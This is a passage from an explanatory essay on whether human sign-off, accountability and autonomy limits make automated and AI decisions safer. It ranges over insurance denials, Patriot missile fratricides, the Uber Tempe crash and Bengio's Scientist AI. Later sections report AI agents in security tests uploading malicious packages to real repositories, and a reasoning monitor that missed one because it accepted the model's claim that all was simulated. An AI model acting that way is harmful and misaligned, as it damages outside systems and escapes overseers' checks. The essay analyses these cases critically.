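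Simply requiring a doctor's involvement in refusals would add little, because many states already did so when Cigna's doctors were signing refusals in batches. The new laws are better to the extent that they specify what the doctor must do. Arizona's wording seems to rule out signing 50 refusals in ten seconds. But a regulator can't easily tell from outside whether doctors are exercising independent judgment, and would need data on review times and successful appeals to find out. The laws also cover only denials, so insurers can still approve care automatically. That makes sense for patients, who rarely suffer from a wrong approval.

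### Two aircraft, two kinds of control

In war, a reviewer may have very little time even if nobody is trying to save money. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air and missile defense batteries shot down two friendly planes, killing three people. The crew approved the first shot but apparently not the second.

On 23 March a Patriot's computer classified a British Tornado returning to Kuwait as a missile designed to home in on radar. The plane's electronic identification wasn't working, and the Patriot crew lacked a full communications link that might have shown them what else was in the air. They believed they were the target, had about a minute to decide, and fired, killing both airmen. The British inquiry found that the crew's training had emphasised reacting quickly and trusting the system. It also judged that the computer would probably have reclassified the plane if they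 had waited.

On 2 April another battery detected what looked like an incoming ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the crew received an order to ready their launchers but no order to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. It destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

The crew that fired on the Tornado could have saved two lives by refusing. But everything they knew about the target came from the machine whose judgment they were supposed to check, and if the threat had been real, waiting might have killed them. Their approval gave the inquiry a decision to examine but gave the aircrew little protection. In the second case, requiring approval might have helped, because the crew hadn't intended to fire yet. Requiring approval can therefore stop a machine from acting before anyone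 means it to, even when they can't tell whether its target is correct.

A working identification system or an agreed safe corridor for returning aircraft would have protected both planes without relying on anyone's judgment in the last minute. Switching the automation off entirely would have created another risk, because the Patriots were also there to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles, which leave operators little time to decide.

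### Twenty seconds for a target

Israeli intelligence officers have described reviews nearly as brief as Cigna's for decisions about whom to kill. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham, citing six unnamed officers, reported in *+972 Magazine* that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases, and that reviewers often spent about 20 seconds on a name before authorising a strike, mainly to make sure the target was a man. One officer said he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval."

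The army denied this account. It told the *Guardian* that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one, and that Lavender is simply a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It also said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently.

The dispute is about both what the machine did and what the people did, and a written rule can't settle what the people did. If the officers' account is accurate, the check would have removed some women whom the system had marked by mistake, because the armed groups' members are almost all men. But it couldn't distinguish a militant from a male relative, or from a civilian who had taken over a militant's phone. If the 10% error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people on it would have been marked wrongly, and most of them could have passed a check that they were male.

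### Who trusts a machine in a national security decision?

Knowing more about AI may make people less likely to follow its mistakes, though knowing only a little may not. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, as the Patriot crews had to do. Participants received advice from either a human analyst or an AI and could then revise their answers.

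People with the least experience of AI were somewhat reluctant to follow it. Those with a little experience tended to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew more. A short course for weapons operators could therefore make some of them more likely to follow a wrong identification. But the participants were members of the public with no military training and were not under threat of attack, so the pattern may not hold for professional crews.

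US policy allows all these arrangements. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve each target. People can exercise that judgment earlier, for instance when a commander decides where and for how long a weapon may operate. Senior officials must also approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before use.

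In November 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed military AI in Shenzhen. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included this, according to Voice of America. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details. In China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). The Tornado crew and an officer who approves a name in 20 seconds would both count as human involvement. To prevent mistakes like these, an agreement that humans must be involved would also have to specify what those humans must know and how long they must have to decide.

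### Token review or no review?

A reviewer who approves everything stops no errors and can be worse than no reviewer, because a refusal letter signed by a doctor looks like a medical judgment and may discourage patients from challenging it. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx refusal. Suppose that 200 of every 1,000 refusals are wrong and that 5% of those 200 patients appeal successfully, so that ten get their money. If the insurer instead told patients that no doctor had looked at the claim and offered a review on request, and a quarter of the wrongly refused patients accepted, a competent reviewer could correct 50 refusals.

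Token review can also let a company avoid a rule that would have forced it to choose a better option. Batch signatures apparently spared Cigna the cost of both properly reviewing claims and paying them. A token reviewer can similarly let a company avoid Article 22 of the GDPR if no court looks closely.

Even a hurried reviewer may stop the most obvious mistakes, such as a woman on a list of male fighters or a missile that nobody meant to launch. People who take part in a process can also tell others about it. Former Cigna doctors and Israeli officers were among the main sources for what the public knows about both systems, and fully automatic systems would have had fewer such witnesses. But Cigna had been using PxDx for more than a decade before the doctors spoke to reporters, so patients can't rely on this protection.

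Robodebt had no human review and no easy appeal. The agency made recipients prove that the computer was wrong, and hundreds of thousands couldn't or didn't. Removing a token reviewer is therefore an improvement only if something more effective replaces her, such as a prompt appeal to someone who will look at the facts. An appeal comes too late if the decision can't be reversed, as with a missile strike.

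## Does holding the reviewer responsible make the review better?

Holding a reviewer responsible can make her more careful, mainly if she knows beforehand that someone will ask how she reached her decision. The threat of blame after an accident seems to help much less, and it can push her towards agreeing with the machine.

The argument that deterrence improves review is quite plausible. People take more care over decisions they will have to answer for, so a doctor who could be sued over an overdose should read the kidney results before she approves the dose. If so, accountability doesn't conflict with safety, because holding her responsible makes her catch more errors. The Cigna doctors who reportedly signed 50 refusals in ten seconds don't refute this, since they apparently had little to fear from a wrong refusal.

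But fear of blame only helps a reviewer who can find the error. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had every reason to be careful, but they had nothing to check except the machine's own classification. A reviewer also needs enough time and the authority to say no, and she has to be blamed for missing errors rather than for overriding the machine.

Suppose, as before, that wrongly rejecting a dose does a quarter as much harm as approving a wrong one. A doctor who cares only about patients should then reject any dose that she thinks has more than a 20% chance of being wrong. For a doctor who cares only about blame, the threshold depends on how much the hospital would criticise her for each mistake. If it criticises both equally, she rejects a dose only when she thinks the chance is above 50%. If it criticises her twice as much for wrongly overruling the AI, her threshold rises to two-thirds,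 and she approves some doses that she thinks are probably wrong. Doubling the penalties for both mistakes might make her read more carefully, but it wouldn't change her threshold.

### Accountable for what?

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, who had measured automation bias in simulated flights, tested accountability as a remedy in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Students who were told they would have to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer automation errors. Making students answer for other parts of the job, such as how fast they responded, did not reduce these errors. A hospital that holds doctors to a target for doses reviewed per hour is making them accountable for speed rather than accuracy.

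Professional pilots were harder to influence. *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found that imposing accountability on them made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable for their performance checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, by Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996), reported a similar link. But conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more, so these links don't show that an employer can produce the feeling by assigning responsibility. Pilots also answer for their flying every working day, so an experiment may add little to the accountability they already feel.

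The closest study to an independent replication is *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, in which 52 students used an automated aid to identify targets in a simulated battle. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but the gap disappeared among students who were held accountable. That is encouraging, though an aid that is wrong 40% of the time gives people many chances to learn to distrust it. There seems to be no published experiment that varies accountability while people review a modern AI, which is surprising because many laws assume that accountability improves review.

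Research on accountability in general suggests why the results differ. In a 1999 review, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded that accountability makes people think harder and more self-critically under fairly specific conditions. People must learn that they will be accountable before they form an opinion. They must also not know their audience's views, because people who know what their audience wants tend to supply it. The audience must be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care more about accuracy and how the decision was made than about the particular result. Tetlock told Beck (2017) that only "quite specialized, carefully crafted forms of accountability" have the desired effect. Tetlock and Mellers (2011) write in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* that other forms can make people defensive and more committed to a failing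 course.

A lawsuit meets some of these conditions. The doctor knows in advance that she could face one, and under negligence law the jury judges whether she took reasonable care, which is a question about process. But patients rarely sue unless something has gone badly wrong, so the jury already knows the outcome. A hospital that reviewed a random sample of the doses she approved each week and asked her to explain them would come closer to what Lerner and Tetlock describe. But if she knew that the person asking favoured the AI, she would have a reason to favour it too.

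### Do doctors who fear lawsuits give better care?

Medicine offers the largest body of evidence on whether legal blame improves professional work, and most of it shows no effect. Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, reviewed 37 studies comparing care where doctors faced more or less risk of being sued. Outside obstetrics, 15 of 20 studies of patient deaths found no link with liability risk, and the other five found limited evidence of one. None of the seven studies of readmissions and avoidable hospital stays found a link. In obstetrics, nine studies found no significant association and seven found limited evidence of one.

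Liability may still improve care despite this finding. An editorial published alongside the review, *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), points out that doctors often know little about changes in the law, so studies of subtle reforms could miss a real effect of the threats doctors do notice. Nearly all the doctors were also liable to some degree, and comparing more liability with less doesn't show what would happen with none. Insurance also pays most awards, which weakens the threat.

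One result favours deterrence. *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality* looked at American states that changed the standard of care doctors had to meet, and found some evidence that treatment improved when the standard rose, but no sign that it got worse when the standard fell. So telling doctors what good practice requires may matter more than increasing the threat of liability. For sign-off, that would mean specifying what a doctor must look at before she approves a dose.

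None of these studies concerned AI. But the threat of liability has had little visible effect on ordinary medicine, which is a reason to doubt that it would make hurried reviewers more careful.

### The penalty for disagreeing

Jurors seem to treat a doctor more harshly when she overruled an AI that was right, but not when she and the AI missed the same thing. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in imaginary lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. The researchers varied what an AI had found and what jurors knew about its accuracy.

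| What jurors read | Share who sided against the radiologist |
|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often scans it clears are abnormal | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The safety case for sign-off depends mostly on the second and third rows, where the AI is wrong and the reviewer is supposed to notice. In those cases, jurors did not blame the radiologist more for missing the AI's mistake, and they blamed her somewhat less when they knew the AI's error rate. Her risk of blame was greatest when she rejected a correct warning.

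The jurors may have been reasonable. If software can find a bleed, that is some evidence that the bleed was visible, and a doctor who has been warned should look again. Following the AI would have saved this patient. But only the overrides that ended badly reach court. A radiologist who correctly dismisses 50 false alarms gets no credit for them, because none of those patients has reason to sue. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that such biases encourage radiologists not to disagree with AI, and that patients then face extra scans, tests and worry. This matters little if a false alarm leads only to a second look at a scan, and much more if it leads to an operation.

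The same team tested a way to reduce the penalty. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 mock jurors (75%) sided against a radiologist who read the scan once, after the AI had flagged it. When she read it first without the AI and then again with it, 74 of 140 (53%) did. She missed the bleed in both versions, so the extra reading helped her defence without helping the patient. In the heart-sound trial, there was no sign that answering before seeing the AI's advice helped people catch its errors. A hospital could easily adopt double reading on its lawyers' advice and assume it had also made patients safer.

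These are judgments about short written cases, without expert witnesses or deliberation, so the exact percentages should be treated with caution. AJMC (2026) also notes that nobody knows whether reading twice would help a radiologist when the AI has missed the problem too. But reviewers' beliefs about what a jury would do may influence them as much as what a jury would actually do.

### When the driver and the car both err

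People blame a machine less for the same mistake when it has a human supervisor. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) asked people about imaginary crashes that killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a backup driver who was supposed to step in, and either could be a person or a machine.

When only the human or only the machine made a mistake, people blamed the one that made it, and they blamed humans and machines equally. When both failed to act, people blamed the human more, by about 17 points on a 100-point scale in one study and 13 in another. In the second study, people gave a fully autonomous car and its maker an average of 75.6 points of blame for failing to avoid a pedestrian. When a human was supervising, they gave the car and its maker 59.5 for the same failure, about a fifth less.

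People rated the human and machine drivers as equally competent, so low expectations of the machine don't explain why they blamed it less. The effect isn't universal, because in a third study, where the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five, people blamed humans and machines about equally. Awad and colleagues worry that juries that blame machines less would put too little pressure on carmakers, and suggest that national safety rules may have to provide that pressure.

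In the blame ratings, a backup system takes all the blame when it swerves wrongly but shares the blame with the driver when it fails to act. *Human Biases Preventing The Widespread Adoption Of Self-Driving Cars* (2021) suggests that makers might therefore build systems that intervene less. This is speculation about motives, and automatic brakes have spread, so the incentive doesn't seem to have stopped makers from selling systems that intervene.

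### Blaming the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Elish (2019) argues that an operator with little control can absorb the blame for an accident and so protect the technology's reputation. The term comes from car design, where a crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A fault shut the reactor down and backup pumps started automatically, but a relief valve had jammed open and cooling water was draining away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core, so the operators had to infer it from the level in another tank. Because that tank stayed full, they concluded that there was too much water and switched the backup pumps off, and more than a third of the uranium core melted.

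Two weeks later, a *Los Angeles Times* front page reported that the accident was "Blamed Primarily on Human Error". The operators had made it worse, but they had acted sensibly on what the panel showed them, and managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe where the trouble began. In the deterrence argument's terms, the operators had authority but no way to detect the error. A gauge would have shown them where the water was, which threatening them with more blame would not have done.

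Operators don't always end up in this position. Elish contrasts the case with the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error. The technician could not see that anything was wrong, and months of inquiry had pointed to the manufacturer by the time newspapers covered the story. Elish's evidence is mostly about news coverage, and she doesn't try to show how often courts or regulators make the same mistake. Her cases suggest that operators are most exposed to blame when the accident is sudden and public and they visibly did something wrong.

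### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over if the car made a mistake. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents in the United States without assigning legal blame, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes what went wrong.

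The evidence against Vasquez was strong. A television show was streaming on her phone throughout the trip, and she looked down for nearly a third of that time. On an earlier pass along the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and looked up one second before it. An attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start braking in time. Vasquez's lawyers said that she had been looking at work messages on another phone. The NTSB concluded that her failure to monitor the road was the probable cause of the crash.

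The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the system discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't predict where she was going. The software also had no way to represent pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

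With 1.2 seconds left, the car's software calculated that it was about to hit her. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case the alarm was false and to give the operator time to take over. If a crash was unavoidable by then, the car wouldn't brake hard just to reduce the impact. Uber had also disabled Volvo's built-in automatic emergency brakes, because Volvo's radar and Uber's might have interfered with each other. Later tests suggested that Volvo's brakes could have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

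So Uber had removed other protections and relied on one person's attention, but did little to maintain it. About five months before the crash, it went from two operators per car to one, which let it run more cars. Its cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. The company had no safety division or formal safety plan. The NTSB named Uber's poor oversight and "inadequate safety culture" as contributing to the crash, along with Arizona's weak regulation and Herzberg's decision to cross where she did.

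Prosecutors charged only the operator, Vasquez. In March 2019 a county attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, as WAMC's *Uber not criminally liable in death of woman hit by self-driving car* (2019) reports. Vasquez faced a negligent homicide charge from September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*.

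Vasquez fits Elish's description only in part. She had working brakes and a clear view, and broke a rule she knew. It doesn't seem unjust to hold her responsible. But her case weakens the deterrence argument, because she was about as accountable as a reviewer can be. She risked her job and a criminal conviction, and someone else's life depended on her, yet she still looked away. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, so an operator could glance at her phone on almost any trip without consequence. A severe penalty that follows one trip in tens of thousands is a weak reason to watch the road on this one. After the crash, Uber installed cameras that alert an operator who looks away for several seconds and send a report to a supervisor. This is also accountability, but the consequence comes within seconds and doesn't depend on anyone getting hurt.

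### Who has a reason to fix the machine?

If reviewers pay part of the damages for a machine's errors, its maker gains less by preventing those errors. Suppose the company behind the dosing AI could spend $1 million to make it take account of kidney disease, and that this would prevent bleeds for which courts would award $2 million. The change is worth making. But if juries put 60% of the fault on doctors, who can't change the software, the maker would save only $800,000 in damages, which is less than the change costs.

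Their hospital is in a better position to demand an improved product or give its doctors fewer doses to review, and it has a reason to do so because it normally pays for its employees' negligence. But it has to know that the product is at fault. If each overdose goes into the records as a doctor's mistake, nobody may notice that they all involved patients with failing kidneys. Some penalties, such as probation or the loss of a medical licence, also stay with the individual doctor.

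Lawsuits, regulators and customers who can go elsewhere still put some pressure on makers. A jury made Tesla pay even though its driver took most of the blame. Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, as the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* notes, and Arizona suspended Uber's testing. When the company resumed testing in Pittsburgh nine months after the crash, it had put a second operator back in each car, left Volvo's automatic braking on and stopped delaying emergency braking. Uber's own simulation found that the new software would have braked more than four seconds before the impact and avoided Herzberg. Uber made all these changes before anyone charged Vasquez, so her punishment can't have prompted them.

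The reply holds best for accidents like this one, where the harm is terrible and public and plainly involves the company's product. It is much weaker when the harm is small and scattered. A patient who loses $350 to a wrong refusal is unlikely to sue, and she may never learn that software was involved. If a product's failures are recorded as its users' mistakes, customers also can't easily switch to a safer one.

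Even at Uber, the pressure came too late to save Herzberg. In the ten months or so before the crash, Uber's occasional checks caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones. It retrained nine and fired the other nine. During the same period, it stopped putting a second operator in the cars.

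## When does restricting an AI's autonomy make it safer?

Restricting an AI's autonomy makes it safer when one mistake could do enormous or irreversible damage and delay would do little harm. It also helps when an error could spread before anyone noticed it, or when nobody can predict how the AI will behave. Limits such as a spending cap or no internet access are often more useful than requiring human approval, because they can prevent harm without anyone reviewing the AI's actions.

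### Irreversible harm

Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to delete old files. One in every 10,000 deletions it attempts would destroy patient records that the hospital needs and can't replace, causing £50 million of harm. A technician must approve each deletion, but she catches only one in ten of these mistakes. She also refuses 5% of the harmless deletions, which wastes £20 of storage each time, and her review delays every deletion, which costs £1.

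By the expected-harm formula, her check averts £500 of harm per deletion (£50 million × 1/10,000 × 10%) and adds about £2, so it is well worth having even though she misses nine mistakes out of ten.

Now suppose the hospital keeps a backup and can restore the lost records for only £20,000. Her check then averts 20p per deletion, less than the £2 it adds. The backup averts nearly £5,000 per deletion, ten times what her check averted without it. A weak human check is therefore most valuable where nobody can make the action reversible, as with a missile strike or a confidential file sent to a stranger.

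The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues apply similar reasoning to much larger losses in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025). They argue that an unlikely event can still be very worrying if it is severe enough. Their main concern is that people could permanently lose control of highly capable AI agents, possibly leading to human extinction. They invoke the precautionary principle, under which people should evaluate a severe risk of unknown likelihood before taking it.

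A one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people has an expected toll of 8,000 deaths, so a restriction that removed a tenth of the risk would save 800 lives on average. But nobody can measure such a probability. If it were one in a billion, the same restriction would save less than one life on average, and it could easily cause more deaths than that by delaying a useful medicine. Bengio and colleagues cite surveys in which many machine learning researchers put the chance of catastrophe from superintelligent AI above 10%. If those researchers are even roughly right, quite burdensome restrictions are justified. For people who think the risk is tiny, the argument supports only light restrictions on the most dangerous actions.

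### One error at machine speed

A thousand copies of one AI can all make the same mistake, whereas a thousand clerks tend to make different ones. Automation had this problem long before modern AI. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out many unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $400 million in about 45 minutes. Gwern Branwen points out in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that a high-speed trading firm could not keep many people in its decision loops and stay profitable, so people struggle to step in before the losses mount.

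Requiring sign-off can limit this kind of damage even if the reviewer never spots an error, because it slows the AI down. Suppose an AI updates 1,000 bank accounts an hour and makes the same mistake in each one. If staff discover the mistake after three hours, 3,000 accounts are wrong. If a clerk has to approve each update and manages 60 an hour, only 180 are wrong, which is 94% fewer. Australia lost this protection under its Robodebt scheme.

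A speed limit would have the same effect without the clerk. The bank could do even better by having the AI pause after the first 50 accounts until someone had examined them properly. Both methods also delay correct updates, so they suit work that isn't urgent.

### Petrov's false alarm

A person may also recognise a situation that a machine's designers never anticipated. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had a few minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He correctly reported a false alarm. The satellites' sensors had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

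Petrov knew things that the system did not take into account. He knew that the satellite system was new and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches, and he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had no such evidence of its own.

Petrov may not have prevented a war, because his superiors would still have had to decide how to respond. The system was non-agentic, since the satellites could only warn, and several people stood between a false alarm and a launch. We also can't tell from one success how often officers in his position would judge correctly. But even a modest chance of catching a false alarm matters a great deal when a mistake could start a nuclear war.

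### An AI whose aims nobody can verify

An AI agent could be wrong, as the Soviet satellites were, but it might also pursue a goal its developers never intended. Bengio explains in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026) how training could produce such a goal. Developers first train a model to imitate human writing, which reflects the goals of the people who wrote it. They then reward the model for completing tasks and for giving answers that human raters approve of. But raters can fall for flattery or tricks, so training may reward behaviour that only looks good.

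The expected-harm calculation is less reliable if an agent behaves well in tests and badly in use, because the error rate usually comes from tests. A measured rate of one mistake in 10,000 could then be far too low. Limits on what the agent can reach still work if the estimate is wrong.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it.

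In its written reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation, despite considerable evidence that they were real. When researchers reran parts of the test with clearer evidence, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but acted much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic calls these two problems biased reasoning and recklessness. In July it had explained the attacks by what the models appeared to believe, but it now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims based only on the models' statements.

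Anthropic had not foreseen misbehaviour this severe from its tests before release. In a later simulation of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. However, these were hacking exercises with the usual safeguards switched off, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. It found no sign that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned task or tried to hide what they had done.

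Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the test systems had been offline, as it intended. That restriction doesn't depend on anyone's judgment, whereas a check that relied on the model's explanations could have failed. One monitor Anthropic tried, which reads a model's reasoning, missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the claim that everything was simulated. Other monitors, which block dangerous actions as they happen, reliably caught the behaviour.

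Human judgment did help in July 2026. According to the *Incident Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a reviewer refused malicious code that an AI agent had submitted to a public software project during an AISI test. A student in Texas had helped by warning the project's maintainer about the code, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. Nobody would have blamed the student for missing it, so the code was caught more because the project was open to public inspection than because anyone feared liability. AISI warns that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on people's vigilance rather than on a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

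### The case against full autonomy

Some researchers think developers should never build the most autonomous agents. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) divides AI systems into five levels by how much the model controls.

1. Simple processor: the model produces an output, which doesn't affect what the program does next.
2. Router: the model chooses between paths that a developer has written.
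3. Tool call: the model chooses a tool and the information to give it.
4. Multi-step agent: the model decides which steps to take and when to stop.
5. Fully autonomous agent: the model writes new code and runs it.

They considered how greater autonomy affects 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety, using research, product descriptions and news reports. They conclude that risks to people increase as users give up control. At the first four levels, the developer controls the code an agent can use and can, for example, block it from communicating with outsiders. An agent that writes its own code might create a security breach no developer foresaw. Steps that are individually safe can also cause harm in combination.

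Their main historical example, like Petrov's story, concerns nuclear weapons. In 1980, American computers wrongly indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared warning systems and discovered the error.

Supporters of full autonomy argue that it could help scientists understand human intelligence. They also argue that AI with human-level general abilities could help solve problems such as hunger and climate change, and would need full autonomy. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control over such an AI if anyone builds it. They prefer "semi-autonomous" systems, which could still do much of the work.

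The paper gives good reasons to expect that more autonomy brings more risk, but it doesn't measure how much more. It finds "no clear benefit" in full autonomy, although its analysis suggests that agents can become more useful and efficient as they gain autonomy. Judging full autonomy requires weighing those gains against the added risks.

The argument also depends a lot on how the paper defines full autonomy. Coding agents write and run new code every day, which seems to put them at level five. But the paper also defines fully autonomous agents as ones that can do this "beyond predefined constraints". By that definition, a coding agent in a sealed environment with no internet access might be acceptable even if nobody approved its commands. The argument is then a stronger case for setting limits the agent can't change than for requiring human approval.

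### Scientist AI

Bengio and his co-authors propose a different kind of restriction, which limits what an AI's training rewards. Their "Scientist AI" would make predictions without having goals of its own. In June 2025, Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, to build it.

LawZero describes agency as depending on affordances (the actions available to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. Its Scientist AI design limits the first two while making the system as intelligent as possible. This is a stricter standard for non-agentic AI than requiring the system to wait for a person's decision. Even if a chatbot can only give advice, its training may lead it to tell users what they want to hear. Scientist AI's training should give it no reason to influence what people do with its predictions.

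Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe how it should work in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. For the hospital's blood thinner, the steps would be roughly as follows.

1. Developers label most of the training text as claims that someone made. The data might record as a fact that a manufacturer called the drug safe for people with kidney disease. Whether it really is safe remains an open question.
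2. The predictor learns to estimate how likely a statement is to be true, given all the data. A second component, the explainer, suggests possible explanations, such as that the manufacturer tested the drug only on people with healthy kidneys. The predictor estimates how likely those are too.
3. Training never rewards the predictor for what happens after someone uses its answers. Developers can't even choose between two versions by comparing their effects in the real world. The paper calls this "consequence invariance".
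4. A guardrail asks the predictor how much a proposed action would raise the chance of a specified harm, compared with doing nothing. If the increase is above a set threshold, the guardrail blocks the action.

The guardrail compares the odds of harm with and without a proposed action. Suppose a patient has a 1% chance of a serious bleed without a dose and a 4% chance with it. The odds rise from about 0.010 to 0.042, roughly fourfold, so a guardrail that allowed them only to double would block the dose. But if the hospital set up the guardrail to consider bleeds and left out strokes, it would block some doses that patients need to prevent strokes, even if the predictor were perfectly honest.

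The safety argument is that a predictor could do serious harm only by underestimating danger in a coordinated way across many questions. Bengio and colleagues argue that very few possible predictors would do this by chance, and that nothing in the training would favour them. Their main theorem has a simple form:

*chance that training produces a dangerous predictor* ≤ *C* × *R*

To define *R*, the paper groups possible predictors by how well they meet the training objective. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training. *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

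The multiplication is easy to accept, but the theorem doesn't supply the two numbers, and nobody has measured them for a working Scientist AI. *C* could be large if training rewarded something that happened to correlate with dangerous behaviour. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect it to be small. They acknowledge that a goal-seeking process could still arise inside the network, but argue that it would have to show up in the explanations or in a pattern of wrong predictions that training penalises. They haven't yet provided a complete method for the first step, separating claims from facts.

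LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that its argument rests on assumptions and isn't an absolute guarantee. The argument doesn't cover deliberate misuse, honest mistakes or the safety of agents built on the predictor.

The design is meant to prevent harm. It doesn't identify a person to blame, and the guardrail could block an action without human review. Bengio and colleagues hope the guardrail could make agents safe enough to use, so restricting one AI might allow other AIs more autonomy.

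LawZero has raised a lot of money but has not yet demonstrated a product. It started with $40 million from philanthropic donors, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* In July 2026, it announced a donation of computing resources from Nvidia, and in September it announced that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million. It plans to show its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail for agents such as Claude and Gemini. Until someone tests that guardrail on real agents, no one can tell whether it catches more dangerous actions than existing automated checks, or how many harmless actions it blocks.

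### When people become the machine's hands

An AI that can't act can still do harm through the people who follow its advice. For example, a model may flatter users by confirming their false beliefs, which Bengio notes sometimes has tragic consequences.

Holden Karnofsky, whom Gwern quotes, argued that advice is safer than action. His model for a safe "tool AI" was Google Maps, which calculates routes and displays the best one but has no reason to trick the driver into taking it. Gwern replies that directions are useful only because people follow them. Drivers who follow them become "appendages" of the tool, and if it sends them all down the same street, they cause a traffic jam much as self-driving cars would.

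A tool might also recommend that it be made an agent. *Tools want to become agents* gives the example of someone asking an AI for the most effective plan to reach a goal. The AI may be the most capable resource available, so the best plan could be to put it in charge.

A user can turn an advisory system into an agent by asking it what to do to reach her goal, doing it, reporting the result and asking again. Bengio and colleagues warn that someone could misuse Scientist AI this way, for example to build a weapon, and want technical, security and legal measures to prevent it. The user still decides on every step, so the AI remains non-agentic in the ordinary sense, but she may simply do whatever it advises.

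Limiting an AI to giving advice offers some protection because people have to carry it out. They work slowly, which limits the damage from a repeated error, and they may refuse to do something obviously appalling. They are much less likely to resist a plausible mistake, as the doctors who followed ChatGPT's wrong diagnoses showed. The limit therefore protects people better from sudden or blatant harm than from persuasive bad advice. Scientist AI's training is meant to remove the incentive to persuade, but it can't stop people from following advice that is simply mistaken.

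### Competition

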